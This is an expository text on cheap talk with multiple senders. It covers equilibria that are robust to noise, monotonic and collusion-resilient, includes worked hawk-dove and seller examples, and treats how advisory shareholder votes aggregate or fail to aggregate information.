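Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, asks which equilibria survive every kind of small noise. The players know that the noise is small, but they may disagree about its form. Each player's strategy must remain nearly optimal. (Exact optimality would be too much to ask, because noise shifts the best boundaries slightly even with one sender.)

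Except under coincidental preferences and priors, only equilibria that Lu calls coordination-free survive. They divide the line into finitely many intervals, as with one sender. At each boundary, only one sender changes his message, and he is indifferent between the receiver's actions on either side. The other senders' messages are the best they can send on both sides, so they don't need to know exactly when he switches.

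A hawk and a dove with biases of 0.04 can use the following equilibrium:

| State | Hawk | Dove | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.085 |
| 0.17 to 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 to 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 0.585 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.835 |

When the state is 0.17, the hawk's ideal action is 0.21, halfway between the actions 0.085 and 0.335. When the state is 0.5, the dove's ideal action is 0.46, halfway between 0.335 and 0.585. If either adviser misreads a state near a boundary, the leader at worst takes the action meant for the neighbouring interval.

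With a uniform prior and quadratic losses, interval lengths follow the same rule as with one sender. Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before it if a hawk with bias $b$ changes his message at the boundary, and $4c$ shorter if a dove with bias $c$ does. With biases of 0.04, neighbouring intervals differ in length by 0.16, so one of them must be longer than 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the cells above. Lengthening the line or adding senders cannot bring such equilibria close to full revelation unless some senders have very small biases.

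Acting on the lower of two reports fails Lu's test, even though this rule is continuous where the reports are equal. The test requires the senders' strategies to remain optimal if the receiver's response to unexpected reports changes slightly. When both senders want a higher action, any weight on the higher report would make them exaggerate. Under replacement noise with equally reliable senders, the receiver should give the higher report half the weight.

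The stricter version of Lu's result allows a small chance that an observation is far from the state, as replacement noise does. Every combination of the messages in use must then occur in equilibrium, as in the table, because the meaning of an unexpected combination would depend entirely on the form of the noise. The milder version assumes that observations are always close to the state, and it allows some combinations never to occur. Lu expects such tests to rule out much less when there are several issues.

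Requiring equilibria to survive small mistakes also changes whom the receiver should consult. Without noise, two senders biased in the same direction can reveal everything if they report at the same time. In Lu's equilibria with a uniform prior and quadratic losses, the receiver does best by listening only to the less biased sender. Krishna and Morgan found the same result for senders who report in turn.

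A second sender helps the receiver a great deal if the two senders have opposing biases. As the line grows longer, her expected loss in her best equilibrium approaches $\frac23(b+c)^2$ for almost all pairs of opposing biases, while with like biases it grows without limit. On a long line she should therefore choose the least biased sender in each direction, and adding others helps only modestly. On a short line, a less biased sender can be slightly worse for her. In Lu's example, where the hawk's bias is 0.075, reducing the dove's bias from 0.0525 to 0.05 raises the receiver's loss from 0.008321 to 0.008333 because one of the five intervals disappears.

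### Adding up the messages

In *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, Lu (2018) narrows the set of equilibria without assuming any noise in what the senders see. In a monotonic equilibrium, no sender's message falls as the state rises, and the receiver's action rises strictly whenever one sender's message rises and no other's falls. The equilibrium in the table is not monotonic, because the hawk sends 1 again in the highest states. The majority rule is not monotonic either, because a change in one message has no effect on the receiver's action.

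The condition on the senders rules out little by itself, since it permits full revelation. Lu justifies the condition on the receiver by arguing that she might misunderstand a message. If she hears a combination of messages that should never occur, she may suspect that she mistook one sender's message for a neighbouring one. She doesn't know which sender she misunderstood, so she chooses an action between those she would take under each possible correction.

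For the hawk and the dove with biases of 0.04, the best monotonic equilibrium has five intervals, with boundaries at 0.072, 0.304, 0.696 and 0.928. Each expert sends 0, 1 or 2. The hawk switches from 0 to 1 at 0.072 and from 1 to 2 at 0.304, and the dove makes the same switches at 0.696 and 0.928. The leader adds the two numbers and takes action 0.036, 0.188, 0.5, 0.812 or 0.964 for totals of 0 to 4 respectively, even when the combination should not occur in equilibrium.

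The hawk is informative only when the state is low, and the dove only when it is high. Above 0.304 the hawk already sends his highest message, so he has no way to push the action up further. Below that, he is the one who holds the action down, and the leader learns from how far he is willing to go. Lu proves that all monotonic equilibria have this order when the senders can be ranked by bias. (With the adding-up rule, they also resist collusion.)

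| Equilibrium with biases of 0.04 | Noise it survives | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hundred cells | Rare replacement errors | 0.000008 |
| Four intervals, every combination used | Any small noise | 0.0068 |
| Five intervals, messages added up | Any noise that keeps observations close to the state | 0.0072 |
| Hawk alone, four intervals | Any small noise | 0.0132 |

With a uniform prior and quadratic losses, a leader who expects a monotonic equilibrium needs at most two advisers, the least biased hawk and the least biased dove. The 2018 draft only sketches the argument, which is that replacing the sender who switches at a boundary with a less biased one makes the intervals more even. If all the advisers lean the same way, she needs only the least biased one.

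When the line of possible states is long, two advisers help the receiver less in monotonic equilibria than in Lu's larger set of equilibria. Along the line, the intervals in a monotonic equilibrium get longer while the hawk is informative and shorter while the dove is, and once they start getting shorter they cannot get longer again. Only the intervals near the two ends can therefore be short, so the ones in the middle grow without limit as the line gets longer.

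## Senders who misreport together

Under the majority rule, two of three sellers can sell a middling product by both calling it good. The usual definition of equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Arieli and colleagues (2023) ask which outcomes remain possible when senders can lie in groups.

Let $x_\omega$ be the probability that a mediator recommends buying when all $n$ senders report the state $\omega$. Let $v_i(\omega)$ be what sender $i$ gains from a purchase in that state, which is negative if he would rather prevent it. If a group's lie changes the probability of a purchase from $x_\omega$ to $q$, each member $i$ gains

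$$(q-x_\omega)\,v_i(\omega).$$

An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if, for every group of up to $k$ senders and every lie they could tell together, at least one member gains nothing. It is strongly $k$-resilient if no member of any such group gains, even at the expense of the others. For $k=1$, both definitions reduce to the truth-telling constraint. (The terms vary. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) uses "$t$-strong" for the weaker condition and "$t$-resilient" for the stronger one.)

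The weaker condition is enough if senders join a lie only when it benefits them. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, were interested in the stronger condition because a single player may control the whole group by hijacking the others' computers, threatening them or paying them.

Group lies are easy to arrange online because one person can pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, puts the average price of verifying a fake Amazon account at $0.12. If 20 honest reviewers know a product's quality, its seller needs 20 fake accounts to match them, and verifying those accounts would cost $2.40 at that price. However, the researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded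 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another.

If fewer than half of the senders can collude, the honest ones are still a majority, so a mediator can sustain the same outcomes as without collusion, whatever the senders' preferences. Once half of them can collude, the outcomes a mediator can sustain depend on those preferences.

### Four senders and two states

Arieli and colleagues introduce their method with an example that has four senders, two states and groups of up to two senders. In state 1, senders 2, 3 and 4 want the receiver to buy. In state 2, senders 1, 2 and 3 want to prevent it.

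Suppose senders 1 and 2 report state 1 while senders 3 and 4 report state 2. If the state is 1, senders 3 and 4 lied. Both want a purchase, so the mediator must not recommend one more often than after honest reports, which means $q\le x_1$. If the state is 2, senders 1 and 2 lied. Both want to prevent a purchase, so $q\ge x_2$. Together these give

$$x_2\le q\le x_1 .$$

The senders therefore rule out any outcome in which the receiver buys more often in state 2 than in state 1.

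They rule out nothing else. If at least three reports agree, the mediator can act on them, and if the reports split two against two, it can recommend buying with probability $(x_1+x_2)/2$. In state 1, two senders who lie together can only lower the probability of a purchase, and every pair includes a sender who wants a purchase. In state 2, they can only raise it, and every pair includes a sender who wants to prevent a purchase.

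Strong resilience can require much more. Suppose sender 1 never wants a purchase and sender 4 always wants one, and suppose senders 1 and 2 report state 2 while senders 3 and 4 report state 1. If the state is 1, senders 1 and 2 lied. They want opposite things, so the mediator must set $q=x_1$ to keep either from gaining. If the state is 2, senders 3 and 4 lied, and they also want opposite things, so $q=x_2$. Hence $x_1=x_2$, and the advice is worthless. Under the weaker condition, the receiver can still always buy in state 1 and never buy in state 2.

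### The inequalities in general

The same reasoning applies to any number of senders and states. Take two states $\omega$ and $\omega'$, and look for a set of reports that could have come from either of two groups:

- a group that lied in state $\omega$, all of whose members want a purchase there
- a group that lied in state $\omega'$, all of whose members want to prevent one there

If such reports exist, the mediator's response $q$ must satisfy $x_{\omega'}\le q\le x_\omega$.

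To find out whether they exist, one need not go through all the groups. A sender who doesn't want a purchase in $\omega$ cannot belong to the group that lied there, so he must have reported $\omega$. That makes him a liar if the state is $\omega'$, so he must want to prevent a purchase in $\omega'$, and there can be at most $k$ senders like him. The same argument applies with the states exchanged. The inequality $x_{\omega'}\le x_\omega$ is therefore necessary whenever

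- $k$ is at least $n/2$
- every sender wants a purchase in $\omega$, or wants to prevent one in $\omega'$, or both
- at least $n-k$ senders want a purchase in $\omega$
- at least $n-k$ senders want to prevent one in $\omega'$.

Each ordered pair of states gives at most one inequality, so $m$ states give at most $m(m-1)$ inequalities. With 20 senders and five states, there are 616,665 possible groups of up to ten senders, but at most 20 inequalities.

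The inequalities order the states by how often the receiver must buy in them. If $x_3\le x_2$ and $x_2\le x_1$, then $x_3\le x_1$. Comparing the states two at a time is enough, because a group's lie always changes a unanimous report into another report, so any longer chain of comparisons must pass through a unanimous report at least every second step.

Arieli and colleagues prove that a mediator can sustain an outcome against groups of up to $k$ senders if and only if the outcome satisfies these inequalities and the receiver does at least as well as she would by always buying or never buying. These conditions are linear in the purchase probabilities, so finding the best outcome for the receiver, for any one sender or for everyone together is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. A similar theorem holds for strong resilience, with a different test for each pair of states.

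The receiver's best outcome never requires randomness. Take any outcome that satisfies the inequalities, draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and let her buy exactly in the states where $x_\omega>t$. Each $t$ gives a definite decision in every state, and these decisions also satisfy the inequalities. Averaging over $t$ gives the original outcome, so at least one $t$ must be as good for her as that outcome. The senders' best outcome may require randomness, as when the artwork sellers pass off one in five near-perfect fakes.

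### How the mediator answers conflicting reports

To sustain an outcome, the mediator needs a response to every combination of reports. If all the reports agree, it uses the outcome's probability $x_\omega$. Otherwise it lists the states in which a group of up to $k$ senders who all want a purchase could have produced the reports, and each sets an upper limit on $q$. It also lists the states in which a group that wants to prevent a purchase could have produced them, and each sets a lower limit. If there are no lower limits, it recommends not buying, and if there are no upper limits, it recommends buying. If there are both, it sets $q$ to the midpoint between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

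With 20 senders and five states, there are about 95 trillion possible combinations of reports. The mediator doesn't have to list them, because it can compute its response to just the combination it receives.

The method depends on the buyer having only two actions. Each sender then wants a purchase to be either more likely or less likely, so the members of a group can all gain only if they want the same change. If the buyer could also rent, a lie might make purchases more likely and rentals less likely, and the group's members would weigh these two changes differently. The requirement that at least one member gain nothing would then become an either-or condition, which a linear program cannot directly handle.

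The definition also keeps the mediator's rule and the receiver's obedience fixed while the senders plan their lie. Replacing the mediator with conversation is difficult when large groups can collude. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008), players can replace the mediator by talking privately, whatever their payoffs, if there are more than $3k$ of them. This game has $n+1$ players, counting the receiver, and collusion matters only when $k\ge n/2$, so it never has enough players. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, more than $k$ players are enough, provided that they don't deviate for a very small gain. But some outcomes, including the buyer's best ones in the product example, need no mediator.

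### Three sellers

Suppose that any two of the three sellers in the product example can collude. All three want a sale unless the product is bad.

If two sellers say "bad" and one says "good", either the product is good and two sellers who want the sale lied, or it is bad and one seller who wants to prevent the sale lied. Hence $x_B\le q\le x_G$. Replacing "good" with "middling" gives $x_B\le x_M$ in the same way. No inequality links good products to middling ones, because no seller wants to prevent a sale in either state. The two conditions are therefore

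$$x_B\le x_G\quad\text{and}\quad x_B\le x_M,$$

just as with two sellers who lie only on their own. These conditions allow the buyer's best outcome, in which she buys only good products and gets 2/3.

The buyer can achieve it by buying only if all three say "good". When the product is middling, two sellers who call it good achieve nothing, because the third contradicts them. Two sellers could block the sale of a good product, but neither wants to. More generally, this rule works when all the sellers have these payoffs and at least one of them stays outside the group.

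If all three sellers can collude, they can agree on the same false report. When the product is middling, they can call it good, so $x_G\le x_M$. When it is good, they can call it middling, so $x_M\le x_G$. When it is bad, they can call it anything, so $x_B$ must not exceed either of the others. A single seller faces the same constraints, so the buyer gets at most 1/3, as she does with one seller.

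In the product example, collusion among all three sellers raises each seller's payoff from 1/3 in the buyer's best equilibrium to 2/3. In the artwork example, collusion among all three hurts the sellers as well as the buyer. If only pairs can collude, the buyer can buy only when all three sellers report an original, and she and the sellers each get 1/3. If all three can collude, she never buys, just as with a single seller, and everyone gets 0.

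If the buyer insists on unanimity and one of the three sellers mistakenly calls a good product middling, the buyer misses a gain of 2 and the other sellers lose a sale. Halpern distinguishes resilience, where those who deviate do not gain, from immunity, where they do not hurt the others. With three sellers, the buyer cannot have full information and be protected against both colluding pairs and one erratic seller. When two say "good" and one says "middling", she cannot tell whether the third made a mistake, in which case she should buy, or the other two colluded, in which case she should decline.

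With more sellers, the buyer can be protected against both an erratic seller and a group that misreports together. For example, with ten sellers she can buy when at least nine say "good". One erratic report then does not stop her from buying a good product. A group of seven cannot get her to buy a middling one, because even if the erratic seller also says "good", there are only eight such reports.

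### Two sellers and a rival

If a rival who never wants a sale replaces one of the three sellers, the buyer can no longer require unanimity, because the rival would call every good product bad.

Three combinations of reports determine what is possible when two senders can collude:

- Both sellers say "good" and the rival says "middling". If the product is good, the rival lied, so $q\ge x_G$. If it is middling, the sellers lied together, so $q\le x_M$. Hence $x_G\le x_M$.
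- Both sellers say "middling" and the rival says "good". If the product is good, the sellers lied, so $q\le x_G$. If it is middling, the rival lied, so $q\ge x_M$. Hence $x_M\le x_G$.
- Both sellers say "bad" and the rival says "good". If the product is good, the sellers lied, so $q\le x_G$. If it is bad, the rival lied, so $q\ge x_B$. Hence $x_B\le x_G$.

Good and middling products must therefore sell equally often, and the buyer gets at most 1/3. She can get that much by buying unless all three say "bad". Under this rule, the rival can't block a sale even if he controls one of the sellers' accounts, because the other seller still won't say "bad".

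| Senders | No collusion | Any two can collude | All three can collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two sellers and a rival | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The rival does harm here because he takes the place of a third seller. If the buyer had three sellers and a rival, she could ignore the rival and again buy only if all three sellers say "good". In general, with at least one seller among the senders, the inequalities give her 2/3 if no group can include all the sellers, or if no group can include all the rivals. In the second case she can ask only the rivals and buy if at least one of them admits that the product is good. If $k$ is at least the number of sellers and at least the number of rivals, she gets 1/3.

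To use these rules, the receiver has to know which outcome each sender prefers. On an open platform, a rival may pose as a satisfied customer. Arieli and colleagues mention that a platform might not know what its reviewers want, but their theorem assumes the senders' preferences are known.

The theorem also does not cover payments between senders. Suppose one of three sellers would gain 5 from the sale of a bad product, while each of the other two would lose 2. If the buyer requires all three to say "good", the first seller could pay each of the others slightly more than 2 to say it, and all three would come out ahead. Strong resilience would exclude this deal, but it also excludes deals in which the others would lose more than the first seller could afford to pay them. An intermediate condition would require only that no group can raise its members' total payoff. Arieli and colleagues leave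 open whether their method extends to this condition.

### Agreements that the senders would break

Under resilience, every lie that benefits the whole group counts as a threat, even if the members would break their agreement to tell it. This can matter in the two-issue construction, where the receiver asks each sender about the issue on which he is unbiased. Suppose sender 1 wants 2 more than the receiver does on issue 1, and sender 2 wants 2 more than she does on issue 2. If both tell the truth, each has a loss of 4.

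Both do better if each overstates the issue he is asked about by 1. The action then rises by 1 on both issues. Sender 1 is now 1 away from his ideal on each, so his loss falls to $1+1=2$, and so does sender 2's. Full revelation is therefore not 2-resilient. But sender 1 would do better still by breaking the agreement and reporting issue 2 truthfully while sender 2 overstates issue 1, which would reduce his loss to 1. Sender 2 has the same incentive, so neither has reason to trust the other unless they can bind themselves.

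A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing agreements, which are those that no smaller group of members would want to break. The agreement about the two issues is not self-enforcing, but an agreement between two sellers to call a middling product good under the majority rule is self-enforcing, because the sale would fall through if either backed out.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) applies this test to senders who lose more from lying the bigger the lie. The receiver has two actions, and the better one depends on whether the state, a number, is above or below zero. Vaccari finds that if the senders report simultaneously, no equilibrium in which they all tell the truth is coalition-proof. Near zero, a small lie is enough to make the wrong action look right, so senders who favour that action gain more from telling it together than they lose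 by lying. Having senders with the same bias report publicly in turn doesn't help, since each can choose to lie only if the earlier ones did.

Vaccari's solution is to have two senders with opposing biases report publicly, one after the other. A truthful equilibrium then exists from which no group can gain by deviating, because any change in the receiver's action hurts one of the two senders. This depends on lying reducing a sender's payoff. If it doesn't, the senders convey nothing, whatever order they speak in.

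### Senders who know different things

So far every sender has known the state. Arieli and colleagues also allow each sender to have his own signal, which gives him partial information about the state. The purchase probability then depends on the whole combination of signals. Combinations that could occur if every sender were honest replace unanimous reports, and the inequalities compare these combinations.

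This extension requires $k$-separability, which means that for every combination of signals, each sender prefers the same action whichever group of up to $k$ senders he belongs to. The condition is needed because members of a group can share what they know, which may change the action they prefer.

In Arieli and colleagues' example, five senders each see 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all want the receiver's action to match the majority of the five signals. Senders 1, 2 and 3 see 0, and senders 4 and 5 see 1. If sender 1 colludes with senders 2 and 3, they know that the majority is 0. If he colludes with senders 4 and 5, they see one 0 and two 1s. As far as they know, the majority is 1 unless both of the other signals are 0, which has probability 1/4, so he wants action 1. The same lie may therefore help or hurt him, depending on whom he colludes with.

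The condition holds if each sender always wants the same action, as the promoter and the rival do. It can easily fail for the sellers in the product example. A seller wants the sale only if he thinks the product has less than a 1/3 chance of being bad, and a colleague's information could change his mind. Even when the condition holds, the calculation may be large. Twenty senders with two signals each can produce over a million combinations, and the number of inequalities can grow with the square of the number of combinations.

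Players who share information can also profit from a deviation that none of them would have tried alone. In an example by Abraham and colleagues, a player can bet on a number, 0 or 1, that only another player knows. He gains 5 if he is right, loses 5 if he is wrong and gets 1 if he doesn't bet. He does not bet unless the other player tells him the number. Abraham and colleagues therefore define resilience so that the members of a group can talk to each other.

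### Collusion on a line

When the state and the action are numbers, collusion is a problem mainly among senders who are biased in the same direction. Suppose two hawks want the action to be 0.2 and 0.3 higher than the leader does, and she acts on the lower of their reports. Each hawk tells the truth if he expects the other to. But if both add 0.2 to the true state, the milder hawk gets exactly the action he wants, and the other gets one closer to what he wants than if both had told the truth.

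A hawk and a dove cannot both gain by misreporting together. Compared with the action the receiver takes when they reveal the state, any higher action is worse for the dove and any lower action is worse for the hawk. Collusion therefore cannot break their fully revealing equilibria, although small mistakes do.

Lu shows that if senders are ranked by bias, every monotonic equilibrium has the same outcome as some collusion-proof equilibrium. Senders are ranked by bias if, whenever one of them is indifferent between two actions, every more hawkish sender prefers the higher action and every more dovish sender prefers the lower one. An equilibrium is monotonic if higher messages always lead to a higher action. It is collusion-proof if there is no state in which a group of senders, of any size and any mix of hawks and doves, can change its messages so that every member gains. The receiver's responses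 stay fixed, perhaps because she does not know that the senders can collude.

The proof uses the rule in which the receiver adds up the messages. Each sender changes his message only within his own range of states, and the most hawkish senders have the lowest ranges. Consider a sender who wants a higher action:

1. If the state is above his range, he is already sending his highest message.
2. If it is within his range, his equilibrium message is already the best he can send, so he cannot want a higher action after all.
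3. If it is below his range, the sender who is informative there is more hawkish, and even that sender doesn't want a higher action. So he cannot want one either.

Every sender who wants a higher action is therefore already sending his highest message, so a group of them cannot raise the total. Likewise, a group that wants a lower action cannot reduce the total.

In the five-interval equilibrium for a hawk and a dove with biases of 0.04, for instance, the leader takes action 0.5 when the state is 0.65. The hawk's ideal is 0.69, so he would prefer the next action, 0.812, but he is already sending 2, his highest message. Only the dove could raise the total, and he prefers 0.5 because his ideal is 0.61. Adding a more biased hawk would not change this, because in the leader's best monotonic equilibrium that hawk sends the same message in every state and has no higher one to switch to.

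If the senders can't be ranked by bias, a monotonic equilibrium may be open to collusion. An equilibrium can also prevent collusion without being monotonic. For example, no joint lie benefits both the hawk and the dove in the four-interval equilibrium where they use every combination of messages.

The adding-up rule protects the leader only against groups whose members must all gain from misreporting. If the hawk took over the dove's account in state 0.65, he could raise the dove's message from 0 to 1, and the leader's action would be 0.812.

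## Many senders with noisy private signals

If each sender sees only a noisy signal of the state, even honest reports can differ. A sender who contradicts two others may be lying, or he may be the only one whose signal was right, so the receiver can't check any report exactly against the others. With many senders, though, their errors may cancel out.

Noise also gives senders a reason to lie. Suppose three sellers advise the buyer, who buys if at least two of them call the product good. Each seller sees the true quality with probability 0.9 and otherwise sees one of the other two, each equally likely. A seller who sees "middling" is pivotal only if exactly one of the others says "good", which happens about 10% of the time if they are honest. In 95% of those cases the product is middling or good, so he wants the sale and says "good". He would do the same however small the noise. When the sellers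 all knew the quality, he was indifferent because he was never pivotal.

In general, a sender should choose his message as if he knew it was pivotal, and infer what signals the others must have seen for it to be pivotal. With many senders, he can learn far more about the state from this inference than from his own signal.

In these models, each sender observes a noisy signal of the same state, and the noise is larger than the small amounts added to test whether equilibria among informed senders are robust. Best, Quigley and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Confer*, instead study senders who each hold an independent piece of the state, so one sender's report is not evidence for or against another's.

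### Advisory votes

Shareholders often vote on proposals that management is free to ignore. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, ask how much management can learn from such a vote, and Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, asks the same about petitions and protests. In the basic model, each of $N$ senders approves or rejects a proposal. The receiver sees how many approve and then either implements the proposal or keeps the status quo, which gives everyone a payoff of 0.

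In the simplest case, everyone wants the proposal in the high state and nobody wants it in the low state. But the receiver, here a manager, gains $t>1$ from a good proposal, while each shareholder gains only 1:

| Payoff from the proposal | High state | Low state |
|---|---|---|
| Each shareholder | +1 | −1 |
| Manager | $+t$ | −1 |

The shareholders and the manager would always agree if they knew the state, but they can disagree when they are unsure. The shareholders want the proposal if the odds of the high state against the low one are at least 1, while the manager wants it if the odds are at least $1/t$.

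Suppose that $t=3$, the two states are equally likely and ten shareholders vote. Each shareholder's signal is right with probability 2/3, so a favourable signal doubles the odds and an unfavourable one halves them. If everyone votes according to his signal, five approvals leave the odds at 1, while four reduce them to 1/4. The manager needs odds of at least 1/3, so she implements the proposal if at least five approve.

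A shareholder is pivotal if exactly four of the other nine approve, which puts the odds that the proposal is good at 1/2. A favourable signal of his own raises the odds to 1, and he is just willing to approve. An unfavourable signal lowers them to 1/4, and he rejects. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, in which the manager implements 92% of good proposals and 21% of bad ones. With a hundred shareholders, the probability of each kind of error is below 0.1%.

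If $t=5$, honest voting is no longer an equilibrium. Odds of 1/4 are now enough for the manager to act, so she needs only four approvals. A shareholder is pivotal only if exactly three of the other nine approve, and even with a favourable signal he then puts the odds at 1/4, so he rejects the proposal whatever his signal.

No other way of voting would inform her either. A vote matters only if a pivotal shareholder with a favourable signal is willing to approve, which requires the odds to be at least 1 when his signal is included. If he rejects instead, the manager can at worst infer that his signal was unfavourable, which divides the odds by four. The odds are then still at least 1/4, so she implements the proposal anyway if $t>4$.

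If a sender sees a favourable signal with probability $\rho_H$ in the high state and $\rho_L$ in the low state, the limit is

$$t<\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_L}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_L}{1-\rho_H}.$$

Below the limit, there are equilibria in which voting becomes almost honest as the number of shareholders grows, and the manager learns the state. Above it, babbling is the only equilibrium, however many shareholders vote. Kailin Chen reviews these results in *Communication with Multiple Senders* and calls them all or nothing.

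### A state in which only the receiver wants the proposal

Chen then adds a disagreement state. A moderately profitable acquisition, for example, may appeal to a manager who wants to run a larger company but not to the shareholders:

| Payoff from the proposal | High state | Middle state | Low state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shareholder | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Manager | $+t$ | +1 | −1 |

Suppose each shareholder sees a favourable signal with probability 2/3 in the high state, 1/2 in the middle state and 1/3 in the low state. If a hundred shareholders vote honestly, the manager can expect about 67, 50 or 33 approvals. She wants the proposal in both the high and the middle state, so she sets her threshold between 33 and 50. If the three states are equally likely, she sets it at 42.

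A shareholder is then pivotal if 41 of the other 99 approve. If he is pivotal and his own signal is favourable, he can conclude that the middle state is more than 90,000 times as likely as the high one. The state is almost certainly middle or low, and he wants the proposal in neither, so he rejects it despite his signal.

The same thing happens whenever the number of approvals makes it easy for the manager to distinguish the three states. The shareholders can therefore convey information only if they vote in a way that keeps the states hard to distinguish. Chen proves that in every informative equilibrium in which all senders use the same strategy, those with favourable signals approve with a probability that falls towards zero as the number of senders grows. The expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit, however many senders there are.

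Senders with unfavourable signals always reject the proposal. If one of them were willing to approve it when pivotal, the manager, who likes the proposal more than that sender does, would want to implement it even without the sender's approval.

The middle state can have this effect even if it is very unlikely. With 1,000 honest voters, an even split is more than $10^{25}$ times as likely in the middle state as in either of the others. The manager would therefore conclude from an even split that the middle state had occurred, even if its prior probability were one in a million. Enough votes can overcome any prior, so honest voting breaks down once enough shareholders take part.

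This also lowers the limit on $t$. When hardly anyone approves, a rejection reveals almost nothing, because nearly all shareholders with favourable signals reject too. Replacing a rejection with a favourable signal then doubles the odds of the high state instead of quadrupling them. A large number of shareholders can therefore inform the manager only if $t$ is below $\rho_H/\rho_L$, which is 2 in the example. At $t=3$, they reveal everything if the middle state is impossible and nothing if it has any positive probability.

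If $t$ is below 2, the vote conveys some information as long as the middle state is not too likely. The next table describes the most informative equilibrium with very many shareholders when $t=1.2$ and the high and low states are equally likely. (All players prefer more informative equilibria.) The last column gives the value of the vote to the manager as a share of what she would gain from learning the state.

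| Probability of the middle state | Approvals needed | Implemented in the high state | In the middle state | In the low state | Share of the value of full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1 | 58% | 47% | 35% | 1% |
| 1/11 | 5 | 76% | 52% | 22% | 40% |
| 1/21 | 17 | 92% | 56% | 8% | 78% |

If the middle state has probability 1/9, the manager implements the proposal when even one shareholder out of a million approves. If its probability is above about 11.5%, babbling is the only equilibrium. As this probability approaches zero, the manager comes close to learning everything. But for any fixed probability she keeps making mistakes, even in the high and low states, where everyone wants the same decision.

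In every informative equilibrium, the shareholders would agree with the receiver's decision after any tally, so she cannot fully learn the state. When there are many shareholders, one with a favourable signal sometimes votes to approve and sometimes to reject, so he must be indifferent between the two when his vote is pivotal. The receiver's threshold is therefore the one the shareholders would choose if they could see the tally. If she could fully learn the state, some tallies would reveal the middle state, and the shareholders would then disagree with her decision.

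A more detailed ballot doesn't help the shareholders. Chen allows any number of possible signals and messages, and considers equilibria in which better signals lead to higher messages and higher messages make the proposal more likely to be adopted. With enough shareholders, everyone without the best possible signal sends the lowest message, and usually those with the best signal do too. Beyond some point, the shareholders' own payoff also generally falls as their number grows.

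These results assume that all senders use the same strategy. Chen conjectures that if they could use different ones, the best equilibrium would have some senders voting honestly and the rest ignoring their signals. The number of honest senders would have a fixed limit, so a manager with a million shareholders would learn no more than she could from a small panel.

### Binding votes and commitment

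A binding vote can aggregate information when an advisory vote fails to. The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) states that if voters want the same thing and vote honestly on independent signals that are right more often than not, a majority vote among enough of them almost surely picks the better of two options. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) showed that large elections also aggregate information when voters are strategic, under any fixed majority requirement short of unanimity. In an advisory vote, the receiver chooses the requirement after she sees the tally. If she favors the proposal more than the senders do, she may act on only a few approvals, so almost everyone has to reject the proposal to stop it. Chen points out that the vote then resembles the unanimity rule, under which elections fail to aggregate information.

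A receiver who can commit to a threshold avoids this problem if there is no disagreement state. She can promise to implement the proposal if, say, half the senders approve, and with many senders she does as well as if she knew the state.

With the middle state, a single threshold does not get the manager the decision she wants. Suppose she promises to act on 400 approvals out of 1,000. Honest votes would almost always give her the decision she wants in all three states. But a pivotal shareholder would infer that the state was almost certainly not high, and reject the proposal whatever his signal. According to Chen, if the manager fixes any threshold between no approvals and unanimous approval, a large group of shareholders adjusts its votes and gets the decision it wants.

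Chen's remedy is for the manager to choose at random between two thresholds without telling the shareholders which one applies. Suppose the high and low states are equally likely. The manager usually requires 400 approvals, but about one time in 7,000 she requires 650. If the threshold is 650, a pivotal shareholder can be almost certain that the state is high, and he wants to approve whatever his signal is. If the threshold is 400, he can be almost certain that the state is low, and he wants to reject.

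The threshold is rarely 650, but a shareholder is much more likely to be pivotal when it is, because 649 approvals from the others is a fairly ordinary result in the high state, while 399 would be very rare in any state. The two effects cancel out, so a shareholder who knows only that he is pivotal considers the high and low states about equally likely and votes according to his signal. The manager then gets the decision she wants more than 99.9% of the time in each state.

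The receiver must be able to commit to the threshold. If the threshold is 650 and 500 shareholders approve, she will be sure that the state is middle and want to implement the proposal anyway. If the shareholders expect her to do so, they stop voting honestly.

*Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009) also uses rare departures from the receiver's preferred rule. A commander asks field officers for their assessments and, with a small probability, compares one officer's report with the majority's. If the two agree, the commander may reward that officer by departing from the decision that looks best. When the officers' signals are accurate, a single officer is unlikely to change the outcome by lying, so a small reward is enough to make him report honestly.

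### Letting senders share their signals

In *Eliciting information from multiple experts* (1999, published in a journal in 2002), Wolinsky analyzed a receiver who favors a policy more than her experts do. The experts can understate the evidence for the policy but not overstate it. If the receiver cannot commit to a decision rule, they reveal nothing useful in equilibrium. If she can commit, in some cases she can get her preferred outcome in all states but one. Wolinsky also found that the receiver can learn more if some of the experts talk to each other before they report.

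The shareholders' vote shows how this can work in the version without a middle state, where individual votes convey nothing if $t=5$. Suppose the high state has a prior probability of 1/3, so the prior odds are 1/2. Nine shareholders form three groups of three. Each group shares its signals and casts one vote, approving if at least two of the signals are favourable. The manager implements the proposal if at least two groups approve.

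A group's majority is right with probability 20/27, so a group's vote changes the odds by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 2 for a single signal. If only one group approves, the odds are about 0.18, which is too low even for a manager with $t=5$. If the other two groups' votes cancel out, a group with two favourable signals and one unfavourable one puts the odds at 1 and is willing to approve, while a group with only one favourable signal puts them at 1/4 and rejects. The manager therefore learns something from the groups, although she would learn nothing if the same nine people voted separately.

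Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini tested this idea experimentally in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*. When citizens shared information within social groups, conflict with the policymaker did less harm and the policymaker made better choices.

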